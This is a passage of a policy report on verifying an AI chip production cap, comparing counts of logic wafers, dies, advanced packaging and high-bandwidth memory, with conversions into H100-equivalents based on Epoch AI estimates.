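# Which manufacturing step to count for AI chips: wafers, dies, advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory

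## The steps in making an AI chip and what a production cap would count

An AI chip is a processor package for training and running AI models. It contains one or more pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, joined to fast memory, and is ready to mount in a server. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the supply of computing power, estimates that Nvidia, the market leader, sold about 4.5 million of them in 2025. A production cap is an agreed limit on how much manufacturers may make in a given period. Governments could cap AI chip production to slow the growth of AI, and some treaty proposals already call for inspectors to monitor chip production.

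An AI chip's logic, memory and final assembly come from different plants, often owned by different companies, which makes it difficult to decide what to count. An inspector could count wafers, dies, memory stacks or finished packages, and each would give a different total for the same production.

### From blank wafer to tested chip

Production starts with a wafer, a blank disc of silicon 300 mm across. *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025) transcribes an Nvidia film that shows how the company's Blackwell chip is made from there. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, builds up the transistors layer by layer through hundreds of steps of chemical processing and ultraviolet printing. A "wafer start" is a blank disc entering this line, and a "wafer out" is the same disc leaving it some months later, carrying dozens of copies of the logic die, the rectangle of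 silicon that does the arithmetic. Blackwell's dies are made with a leading-edge process, meaning one of the densest in volume production. The term here covers the generations that manufacturers sell as 5 nm and below.

The next step is to test the dies, cut the wafer apart and discard the dies that failed. The fraction that passes is the yield. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its data on chip components, gives yields of 50–85% for logic dies made on advanced processes, with lower yields for large dies because each one is more likely to contain a defect. A company can package the working logic dies immediately or store them for later packaging in a die bank.

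Other companies make the memory, on a separate production line. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is a stack of DRAM dies (DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers). Slides by Hsu (2025), with data from the market research firm TrendForce, describe the steps. The manufacturer etches deep holes into a DRAM wafer, fills them with copper, and adds wiring and solder bumps. It then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds down the back, adds more bumps to the thinned side and removes the carrier. Finally, it stacks the dies and moulds them into a block. Each layer is 30–50 thousandths of a millimetre thick, according to TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025), and a stack usually has 4, 8 or 12 layers on top of a base die that connects the memory to the processor. This design makes the memory fast. One HBM4 stack moves over a terabyte of data a second, about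 forty times as much as a module of DDR4, an older standard memory.

The base die of an HBM4 stack needs so many connections that memory makers have turned to TSMC and other contract manufacturers to make it. TSMC offers two logic processes for this die, one of them at 5 nm, so a count of leading-edge wafers could include some silicon that belongs to memory.

Advanced packaging joins logic dies to memory. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). The packager sets logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Interposers are also made on wafers. In Nvidia's film, 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks go onto one interposer wafer. Each Blackwell chip has two dies and eight stacks, so one interposer wafer gives at most 16 chips. If the joining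 fails, the dies and memory already in place are scrapped with the package.

"Wafer" can mean a logic wafer, a DRAM wafer or a packaging wafer, so a declaration of "10,000 wafers" is useless until the declarer says which kind.

After baking, moulding and curing, the packages go to a testing company, KYEC, which runs each one in an oven at 125 °C for several hours. A package that survives is a finished AI chip. Foxconn then mounts it on a circuit board with thousands of other parts, but this is server manufacture, which a cap on chips would not count.

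The table sets out the objects in this sequence. The times in weeks are Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's chips.

| What exists | What an inspector would count | Time to the next point |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer entering the logic line | Wafer starts | Some months |
| Finished logic wafer | Wafers out | 1–4 weeks, for testing and dicing |
| Loose logic dies | Good dies | None fixed; a die bank can hold them |
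| Finished HBM stacks | Stacks, or gigabytes | None fixed; buyers can store them |
| Logic and memory entering the packaging line | Packaging wafers | About 8 weeks, including final assembly and test |
| Tested package | AI chips | Usually sold within about a quarter, sometimes after several |

Estimates differ on how long high-bandwidth memory takes to make. I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* reports TrendForce's estimate of more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, the current standard memory. In its model of chip production at the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI allows only five months from the start of the memory wafer to the finished AI chip, even though that period covers more steps. On either estimate, the memory in an AI chip that finishes testing in December was a blank wafer in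 July or earlier.

Because of these delays, a producer whose output is growing could honestly declare its wafers and its chips for the same calendar year, and the two figures would not match. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the chips made from it are sold, so it assigns 77% of the logic in chips sold in one quarter to the quarter before.

### Why count production at all

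Finished chips go to cloud companies, laboratories, universities and governments in many countries, and an inspectorate counting them in use would have to find all those owners. There are far fewer manufacturers to find, and their plants stay in one place.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, rests on the same reasoning, since it limits the output of a small number of chemical plants as well as national consumption. Ambler (1986) argued in *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies* that enforcement is generally cheapest where there are few producers. The paper also argued that only a handful of firms worldwide made CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases at issue, while the industries using them were fragmented. The United States then applied its limits through producers instead of users, as Federal Trade Commission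 staff noted in 1988.

A CFC plant produces the finished substance, which an inspector can weigh, but an AI chip is made across several plants. The agreement therefore has to choose one or more of those plants as the place to count.

### Capacity, output and stock

Published figures on chip supply can describe capacity, output or stock, and confusing them leads to large errors. Capacity is the most a production line could make in a month. Output is what the line actually made over some period. Stock is what exists on a given day, regardless of when it was made.

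TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' year-end figures of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for 2025. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, TSMC could have processed at most about 645,000 wafers in 2025. Multiplying the 2025 year-end midpoint by twelve gives 840,000, which is too high because it ignores the growth during the year. Actual output could be below even the lower figure, because a line with too few orders stands partly idle.

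Ambler drew the same distinction for CFCs, where governments could cap either production capacity or actual production. Capacity is probably easier to inspect, since machines stay where they are. But capping it limits chip output only loosely, because the same machines produce more good chips whenever the yield improves.

Sales also measure output poorly. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000–700,000 chips. A count based on revenue would have missed those chips, even though making them had used logic wafers, memory and packaging.

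Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of inventory across the whole company in its January 2026 accounts, made up of $8.8 billion in finished goods, $8.8 billion in work in process and $3.8 billion in raw materials. A production cap would not affect the finished goods. Whether it would cover the unfinished inventory depends on which manufacturing step it counts. Suppose a company has a bank of unpackaged dies when the agreement takes effect and packages them a year later. A cap on packages would count all of those chips, while a cap on wafers would count none of them, because the wafers were made before the agreement.

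This section covers output and considers stock only where stored parts are made into new chips. Output still has to be defined. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 1*, which sets out the Montreal Protocol's definitions, subtracts any amount that approved technologies destroy or that other chemical processes use up as raw material, and it excludes recycled material. A rule for chips would need similar decisions about scrap and salvage.

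### Four tests for a counting point

The best step to count depends on how few firms control it, how hard its output is to hide, how easily something uncounted can replace that output, and how closely the count tracks the computing power available for the most capable AI models of the day.

The fewer firms there are at a step, the fewer sites inspectors have to watch and the fewer governments have to agree. All the steps look good by this measure. Analysts usually put TSMC's share of the world's advanced logic capacity at roughly 90%. Three companies make nearly all HBM, with TrendForce projecting 59% of 2025 shipments for SK hynix and about 20% each for Samsung and Micron. Nvidia's film names TSMC, SPIL and Amkor as the firms that package Blackwell. But an agreement needs the number of firms to stay small while the cap is making chips scarce and expensive, and CFCs are a warning that it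 may not. A few transnational companies at first controlled the production patents, according to C2ES's *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (2015), but new plants proved easy to build in developing countries. A leading-edge chip plant is far harder to build than a CFC plant, but China is building up its own producers of both logic and memory.

A producer can hide output by running a secret plant or by under-reporting at a declared one. This has probably happened at least once under the Montreal Protocol. Mongabay's *The HFC challenge* (2021) describes an unexpected rise in CFC emissions, a possible violation by Chinese factories that was discovered and stopped only after the gas had been produced. CFCs can be detected in the air, but chips leave no such trace and are easy to store. Before American export controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled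 roughly 13 million HBM stacks, by Epoch AI's estimate. At 11 by 11 mm each and the 0.72 mm thickness of the HBM3 generation, that many bare stacks would fit in little more than one cubic metre. Warehouse searches would not find a stockpile that small, so the stacks have to be counted before they leave the plant.

A buyer can hide its identity without hiding any wafers from a production count. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite export controls. A count of wafers at TSMC would have included all of them and been wrong only about where they were going.

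Whether a part can be replaced is a matter of degree, because most substitutes reduce performance. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and thinks that half of them, all Ascend 950PRs, will use a cheaper memory instead of HBM. If that is right, a count of HBM would miss half of Huawei's chips that year. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and suits a narrower range of work. A rule that counted only logic wafers at 5 nm and below would also miss the 950's dies, which Huawei's Chinese supplier, SMIC, makes on a 7 nm process.

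The steps differ most in how closely their output tracks AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four big American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The rest went to phones, PCs, networking equipment and other uses. But the same four took about 90% of the HBM market and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025. Under a cap on total wafers, Nvidia could therefore outbid phone makers for space at TSMC, and the number of AI dies could double without TSMC starting any more wafers.

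Counting finished chips avoids that problem but doesn't account for the large differences in computing power between chips. Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips are about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million for 2026, but less than 4% of Nvidia's total when measured in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on an older Nvidia chip.

A step can do well on one test and badly on another because the causes are unrelated. Few companies make leading-edge logic because it is so hard to make, but phone makers want it too. HBM goes almost wholly to AI because hardly anyone else will pay for it, but a designer who cannot get enough can sometimes redesign the chip to use slower memory.

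The results can also change with the market. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the binding step, meaning that its scarcity limited how many AI chips manufacturers could make. HBM became the binding step during 2025, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years as new designs move to 3 nm. While a step is binding, nearly all its output goes straight into chips, so a count there closely tracks chip production. Once the step is no longer binding, parts pile up in storage or go to other buyers, and the count becomes a much weaker measure of chip production. If negotiators chose the step that was scarcest when they met, a different step could be the scarcest within a year or two.

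## Converting wafers, dies, packages and memory into computing power

A cap on AI chips is meant to limit computing power, but inspectors would count wafers, dies, packages or gigabytes of memory. Anyone who sets the cap or checks a declared figure has to convert between these counts and computing power. The result depends on how fast the finished chip is, how much of each part goes into it and how much manufacturers scrap.

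### Measuring computing power in H100s

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the highest number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up eight binary digits, because it believes AI companies now widely use it to both train and run models.

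The operations also have to be "dense", meaning that the chip carries out every one of them. Nvidia's chips have a shortcut for calculations in which half of the numbers are zero in a regular pattern, which doubles the speed Nvidia can advertise. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with the shortcut, so its dense rate is 1,979 trillion. For a server with eight B200s, from the later Blackwell generation, Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion a second, again with the shortcut. Each B200 therefore performs 4,500 trillion dense operations a second, or 2.27 H100-equivalents. But the same page gives the 8-bit speed of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, without the shortcut. Comparing the two listed figures directly would make Rubin seem about twice as fast as the B200, when it is nearly four times as fast.

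The choice of numerical precision can also change the result. Epoch AI says this choice rarely matters, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Rubin is an exception. Nvidia rates it at 17,500 trillion dense operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic but 4,000 trillion in 16-bit, so one Rubin equals 8.8 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and 4.0 in 16-bit.

Even "8-bit" speed is ambiguous, because chips can treat 8-bit numbers as integers or as floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range. Nvidia's latest designs are slow with integers. The B300, an upgraded B200, is 2.27 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit floating point but about a tenth as fast with 8-bit integers. An agreement would have to name the format or use the chip's speed in whichever format is faster.

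Peak arithmetic speed also doesn't account for memory, although a chip running a language model often has to wait for data. Nvidia lists the same arithmetic speed for the H200 and the H100, so each counts as one H100-equivalent, but the H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35. In Nvidia's own comparison, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100.

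In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, compares how well chips perform inference (running a trained model), using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A cap in H100-equivalents would therefore have missed much of the growth in what the chips could do.

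The H100-equivalent is still probably the better unit for a cap, because anyone can calculate it from a specification sheet. An index of real performance depends on which models people run, so the parties to an agreement would have to renegotiate it as the models changed.

### Epoch AI's conversion formulas

Epoch AI built its component model to find out how much of the world's chip-making capacity goes into AI chips. The model starts from the number of finished chips and works backwards to the parts that manufacturers must have used:

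logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in gigabytes = chips × gigabytes per chip ÷ packaging yield

"Chips" here means packages that passed their final test, whether or not anyone has bought them. "Dies per wafer" is the number of complete dies that fit on a wafer before testing, divided by the number of dies in each chip. If 60 dies fit on the wafer and each chip has two logic dies, the figure is 30. "Die yield" is the fraction of those dies that work.

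"Packages per wafer" is the number of interposers that fit on one packaging wafer. Epoch AI estimates it by laying out each chip's logic dies and memory stacks on paper and measuring the space they need. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because when a package fails, the dies and memory in it are lost too.

Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, multiplying gigabytes by an estimated price, because its figures for the whole HBM market are in dollars. Gigabytes would suit a cap better because prices change. The memory formula starts from finished stacks, so it doesn't account for failures inside the memory plant. Starting from a count of DRAM wafers would require another yield factor.

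To convert a count of parts into a number of chips, an inspector reverses the formulas and multiplies by the yields. For example, the number of chips from 10,000 logic wafers is 10,000 × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield.

### From wafers to B200s

The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each and 192 GB of HBM. Nvidia describes the dies in all its Blackwell products as "reticle-limited", meaning they are about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

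A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. Epoch AI excludes the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer, so d is 294 mm. If A is 800 mm², the formula gives 85 − 23 = 62 dies. Sawing the dies apart also requires narrow gaps between them, so 60 is a reasonable round number.

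Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* points to a similar figure. It puts the logic in each B200 at $900. If a wafer costs $17,000, it must therefore yield enough good dies for about 19 chips, or 38 dies at two per chip. If 60% of dies pass, the wafer holds about 63 in total.

For packaging, Nvidia's film showed 16 Blackwell chips on one interposer wafer. Epoch AI estimates that packaging a B200 costs $1,100 and a packaging wafer costs $17,000, which implies a similar number, about 15 chips per wafer.

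The yields are much less certain. Epoch AI assumes that between 40% and 70% of B200 dies work, most likely 60%, and that between 65% and 95% of packages work. It also estimates that failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of a B200, which holds $3,800 of logic and memory. That implies a packaging yield of about 79%, close to the 80% midpoint of its range.

With those central values, a logic wafer starts with 60 dies, of which 36 work. These make 18 two-die packages, of which 14.4 survive on average. At 2.27 H100-equivalents per package, one wafer yields about 33 H100-equivalents. The table repeats the calculation for each unit that an inspector might count, at the central, lowest and highest yields.

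| | Lowest yields | Central yields | Highest yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Packaging yield | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| B200s per logic wafer | 7.8 | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| H100-equivalents per logic wafer | 18 | 33 | 45 |
| H100-equivalents per good die entering packaging | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| B200s per packaging wafer | 10.4 | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| H100-equivalents per packaging wafer | 24 | 29 | 35 |
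| B200s per terabyte of HBM | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| H100-equivalents per terabyte of HBM | 7.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| H100-equivalents per finished package | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |

The number of finished chips from a logic wafer is about 2.6 times as high in the best case as in the worst, because it depends on both die yield and packaging yield. The highest die yield is 1.75 times the lowest and the highest packaging yield is 1.46 times the lowest, and multiplying the two gives about 2.6. Estimates based on good dies, packaging wafers or gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory depend only on packaging yield, so they vary by a factor of 1.46, while a count of finished packages needs no yield assumption.

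The two yields are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If they vary independently, with 60% and 80% as the most likely values, a logic wafer will produce between 10 and 17 chips about nine times in ten, which is still an error of about a quarter in either direction.

A declaration of 10,000 logic wafers, all for B200s, gives a central estimate of 144,000 chips, or about 327,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 177,000 to 454,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who knows the exact number of wafers but not the yields could be wrong by more than the output of a sizeable chip programme.

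Yields also tend to rise as manufacturers gain experience. Epoch AI says that Blackwell's packaging yields were low early in production and have since improved. A producer that moved from the central column of the table to the right-hand one would get 39% more chips from the same logic wafers. A wafer cap based on the earlier yields would allow those extra chips.

By these formulas, a million B200s require about 69,000 logic wafers, 78,000 packaging wafers and 240 million gigabytes of HBM (10 million stacks of 24 GB) at the central yields. The B200 uses slightly more packaging wafers than logic wafers because the interposer has to hold eight memory stacks as well as the logic dies.

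### How the conversion changes with each generation

New chips get more computing power out of the same parts, so an agreement would need new conversion factors for each model. The next table gives these factors for five Nvidia chips. They cover only parts that end up in a working chip, so they don't account for yield.

| Chip | Logic dies | HBM (GB) | H100-equivalents per die | H100-equivalents per package | H100-equivalents per terabyte of HBM |
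|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.5 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.1 |
| B200 | 2 | 192 | 1.14 | 2.27 | 11.8 |
| B300 | 2 | 288 | 1.14 | 2.27 | 7.9 |
| Rubin | 2 | 288 | 4.42 | 8.84 | 30.7 |

The arithmetic speeds come from Nvidia. The memory figures for the B200 and B300 come from Epoch AI and are higher than those in Nvidia's server specifications. Epoch AI gives 192 GB for each B200, while Nvidia (2026) lists 1,440 GB for a server with eight of them, or 180 GB each. The difference is probably memory that is in the package but not available to the user. A count at the memory plant would include it, so the larger number is the right one for a cap.

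Counting memory makes the H200 look 76% larger than the H100, because it has 141 GB instead of 80 GB, although their arithmetic speeds are identical. By the same measure, the B300 is 50% larger than the B200, but its 8-bit speed is the same. Under a cap on HBM, a manufacturer that wanted as much arithmetic as possible would go back to the designs with less memory. The Llama comparison suggests that those chips would perform worse in practice.

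From the H100 to the Blackwell B200, computing power per package rose 2.27-fold but computing power per die rose only 14%, because most of the gain came from putting two dies in one package. A limit on the number of packages would therefore have allowed nearly all of the 2.27-fold increase, while a limit on the number of dies would have allowed only 14%.

Rubin does 3.9 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a B200 but takes up about as much of a wafer. It also has two dies, which Nvidia describes as reticle-limited, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts them at around 800 mm² each. Neither a die count nor a package count would show any of the increase in computing power.

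HWCooling reports that Nvidia planned a package with four dies and, according to unofficial accounts, cancelled it because of technical problems. That chip would have counted as one package, the same as an H100.

A die count also needs a definition of a die. Nvidia's specifications list 12 chips in each Rubin package. TechSpot counts two compute dies and eight memory stacks, and the other two chips presumably handle connections. A Rubin package would count as four dies if the rule covered every logic die, or two if it covered only those that do the arithmetic.

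For other designers' chips, unit shipments and computing power can diverge within a single quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because more of the chips were a newer type.

Recording each chip's model would solve this problem for finished packages, since the inspector could look up the model's speed. This is harder at earlier steps. A logic wafer usually carries copies of a single design, so an inspector can still identify the chip, but an HBM stack could go into any compatible package.

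### How much of each step goes to AI

A cap on total output also has to allow for other users of the same parts. Epoch AI estimated the share used by the four big American chip designers by converting their chips into parts and dividing by the world's supply.

Each supply figure comes from a different kind of evidence. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC has roughly 90% of the market, so the world total comes to 445,000. The same method gives about 3.8 million wafers for the 3 nm and 5 nm families combined in all of 2025.

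SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated TSMC's 3 nm shipments separately and got 385,000 for that last quarter. Epoch AI's figures were 4% to 13% higher in every quarter of 2025, perhaps because it used a fixed price when the real one varied.

For packaging, Epoch AI uses the analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity. For HBM, it relies on Micron's statement that the whole market was worth about $35 billion in 2025, up from $18 billion the year before. It spreads this over the quarters by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share.

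This method gives the 2025 shares already mentioned for HBM (about 90%) and CoWoS (87%), but it puts leading-edge logic at 10% instead of the 11% in Epoch AI's May 2026 introduction to the data. Nvidia alone took 69% of the HBM, 58.5% of the packaging and 7.4% of the logic.

Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives 12% for logic and more than 90% for both packaging and HBM. Part of the difference arises because the 12% estimate assumes that logic wafers come out 16 weeks before the chips ship, instead of ten, and so compares the chips with an earlier, smaller supply of wafers. The calculations below use the methodology's figures.

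Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's model. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI's figure is 187,000. TrendForce estimated Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, one percentage point below Epoch AI's figure. The largest gap is for Google's chips in 2025, for which JP Morgan estimated 96,000 packaging wafers and Epoch AI 81,000, though JP Morgan may have included chips that Broadcom makes for other customers.

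This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because all the estimates rest on similar public information. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the companies don't disclose yields, dies per wafer or packages per wafer, so these figures come from published specifications and analysts' reports.

### How much AI could grow under a frozen total

If an agreement froze world output at one of these steps at its 2025 level but didn't limit who could buy it, AI chip designers could still make more chips by outbidding other buyers until they had all of it. If their initial share is s, their chip output could grow by a factor of at most 1 ÷ s, provided that chip designs and yields stay the same.

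| Step with a frozen total | Share of the four designers in 2025 | Largest possible growth |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | 10% | 10-fold |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | 87% | 15% |
| HBM | 90% | 11% |

The result for logic is sensitive to small changes in the estimated share. If the share is 12% instead of 10%, the limit falls to 8.3-fold. With either share, a freeze on wafers would allow far more growth than a freeze on packaging or memory.

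For comparison, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, quarterly sales of computing power would take about two and a half years to grow tenfold, but only eight weeks to grow by 15% and six weeks by 11%.

The limit of tenfold growth is theoretical, because reaching it would leave no wafers for leading-edge phone or PC processors. Governments would probably step in earlier. But much less growth would be enough to defeat the purpose of the cap. If AI designers raised their share of wafers from 10% to 30%, they would triple their output and still leave 70% of the wafers for other uses.

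The limits for packaging and HBM are, if anything, too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that the supply the four designers didn't use includes purchases by other AI chip makers, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. Some of it may also be unused capacity, suppliers' stock or error. If half of the remaining 10% of HBM already went into AI chips, the AI industry as a whole could grow by only about 5%.

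In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder for HBM rose to more than a third of supply. Epoch AI attributes much of this to Chinese stockpiling before export controls. An agreement that treated the remainder as memory for other uses would have misclassified that stockpile.

New designs weaken all three limits. A Rubin has the same 288 GB of memory as a B300 but does 3.9 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. If the whole industry switched from chips like the B300 to chips like Rubin, a freeze on HBM would allow computing power to more than quadruple instead of growing by 11%. Future chips with less memory for each operation would weaken the limit further. To hold computing power steady, negotiators would have to lower the gigabyte cap as chips improved, or set the cap in H100-equivalents.

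### Why the cap has to apply at the binding step

Manufacturers can make only as many AI chips as the scarcest part allows:

chips = the smallest of (chips the logic can supply, chips the packaging lines can handle, chips the HBM can supply)

The next table illustrates the method by converting the world's entire 2025 supply into a single kind of chip, though the real supply went into many different products. It uses the central yields from the B200 example, an HBM price of $15 per gigabyte and the same package size for the B200 and B300.

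| Step | World supply in 2025 | Enough for this many B200s | Enough for this many B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 3.8 million wafers | 55 million | 55 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 645,000 wafers | 8.3 million | 8.3 million |
| HBM | 2.3 billion GB | 9.7 million | 6.5 million |

If all the chips made had been B200s, packaging would have limited output to 8.3 million, whereas HBM would have limited it to 6.5 million if they had all been B300s. Factory capacity is the same in both cases, so the limiting step depends on the chip's design as well as on that capacity.

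This comparison doesn't depend on the packaging yield, because failed packages reduce the packaging and HBM figures by the same proportion. It also holds for any HBM price between $14 and $17, the range Epoch AI uses for the B200's memory.

A cap on a manufacturing step with spare capacity doesn't reduce chip output until it has removed all the spare capacity. In the B300 case, an agreement could cut packaging capacity by up to a fifth without reducing chip output. If AI designers could buy all the remaining logic wafers, it would have to cut wafer supply by nearly nine tenths before output fell. Any cut in HBM supply would reduce output.

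A strict enough cap can make any step the one that limits chip output. If negotiators limited packaging to 3 million chips a year, packaging would be the scarcest input regardless of how much memory or logic was available. But a cap near current production levels, which is the easiest kind to negotiate, may remove only spare capacity and leave output unchanged. Spare capacity also changes as manufacturers expand, so an inspector would need to know the capacity at the other steps to tell whether the cap was having any effect.

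### How the binding step moved between 2024 and 2026

The bottleneck's move from packaging to HBM is visible in how much of each the four designers used. Epoch AI estimates that they used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. The share then fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC quickly expanded its lines.

The supply of HBM tightened over the same period. The four designers used between 64% and 68% of it throughout 2024 and 97% by the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia moved to the B300, which has more than three times as much memory as the H100. American export controls also shut out most Chinese buyers, and the American designers used all the HBM this freed up, along with nearly everything the memory makers added.

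These quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones. The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 includes much of the stock that Nvidia reported in January 2026, and the 97% would change under a different assumption about when Nvidia bought the memory. For the whole year, Epoch AI gives around a 5% chance that its estimate of the four designers' HBM use exceeds the actual supply.

TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (April 2026) describes CoWoS as continuously short since 2023, which conflicts with the view that the packaging shortage eased. The two accounts may be describing different kinds of packaging. Epoch AI notes reports that stocks of CoWoS-S, which Nvidia used for the H100's generation, built up in mid-2025, while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed scarce. An average over the two would show spare capacity that Nvidia could not use for its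 newest chips.

Logic capacity became scarce next. TrendForce reported that AI designers were moving from 4 nm to 3 nm processes between late 2025 and 2026, before most makers of phone and PC processors had moved on to 2 nm. Samsung and Intel were still behind TSMC at 3 nm, so nearly all of the demand fell on TSMC. TrendForce expected the packaging shortage to ease slightly by 2027.

Memory was still short in May 2026, when Epoch AI described all three HBM suppliers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to continue through 2027. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity also remained short, so logic, packaging and memory were all tight by late 2026.

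When every step is in short supply, a cap on HBM or packaging would start to limit AI chips almost immediately, because AI designers already buy nearly all of the output. A cap on logic wafers would have a less immediate effect, because AI designers could still outbid phone and PC makers for them. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers together.

The shift would take time. TrendForce notes that companies settle most chip designs one to three years before production, and a phone maker that has designed a processor for 3 nm can't quickly move it to another process. AI designers also can't use every leading-edge wafer for every chip, since Rubin needs 3 nm and the 5 nm family made up well over half of the 2025 total. The room for growth under a frozen wafer total is therefore much less than tenfold over a year or so. It gets closer to tenfold over several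 years, as designers plan new chips around the wafers they expect to buy.

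## Counting at the logic fab: wafers or dies

At a fab, the plant that prints processors on wafers, an inspector can count the wafers that go in or come out, or wait for the electrical test and count the dies that work. Sometimes a specialist company tests the wafers in a different building, but they arrive there within weeks.

Counting wafers is simpler than counting dies and can be done earlier. Leading-edge wafers are all the same size, and a count of wafer starts gives several months' warning of future chip output. But it doesn't show which chips the fab is making, and only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers are used for the big American designers' AI chips. Counting dies requires more access to the producer's records, but it lets the inspector match each die to a particular design.

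### What an inspector could see

Wafers travel through a fab in sealed plastic carriers that hold up to 25 each, and overhead robots move the carriers between machines. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 million leading-edge wafers for 2025, which would fill about 153,000 carriers, or roughly 420 a day worldwide. Cameras and spot checks could keep up with that number, but they would have to be at the entrance and exit of the production line. A wafer returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, so a counter in the middle would register it on every pass.

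An inspector would look at the masks to find out which chips are on the wafers. A mask is a plate with the pattern for one layer of a chip, and a leading-edge design needs a set of several dozen. The fab can't print the design without them, and its software records which masks it used on each batch. An agreement could require fabs to register every mask set and name the product it prints. Inspectors would then need to read only the masks' serial numbers, not the patterns, which chip designers guard closely.

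A mask set identifies a design but not its real owner. When Huawei obtained TSMC wafers through Sophgo, a register would presumably have listed the design as Sophgo's. Someone would have had to compare the masks with a die from one of Huawei's chips to expose the arrangement.

Once the wafer is finished, a machine presses fine needles onto each die and runs electrical tests. This produces a map of the wafer with a grade for every die, and adding up the maps gives the die count. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, so a die count lags only slightly behind a count of finished wafers. A die count is weaker evidence when the producer both draws the map and decides what counts as a pass, as it does here. Inspectors could check this by retesting a sample of the failed dies.

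They would also need to account for scrap. Over any period, wafers started should equal wafers finished plus wafers scrapped, adjusted for any change in the number still on the line. The dies on a finished wafer should equal those that pass testing plus those that fail. The easiest way to hide output at a declared fab is probably to report good silicon as scrap, so inspectors would want to watch the producer destroy the scrap. Fabs also run wafers just to check their machines, and these need a separate entry in the accounts.

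### Who makes leading-edge logic

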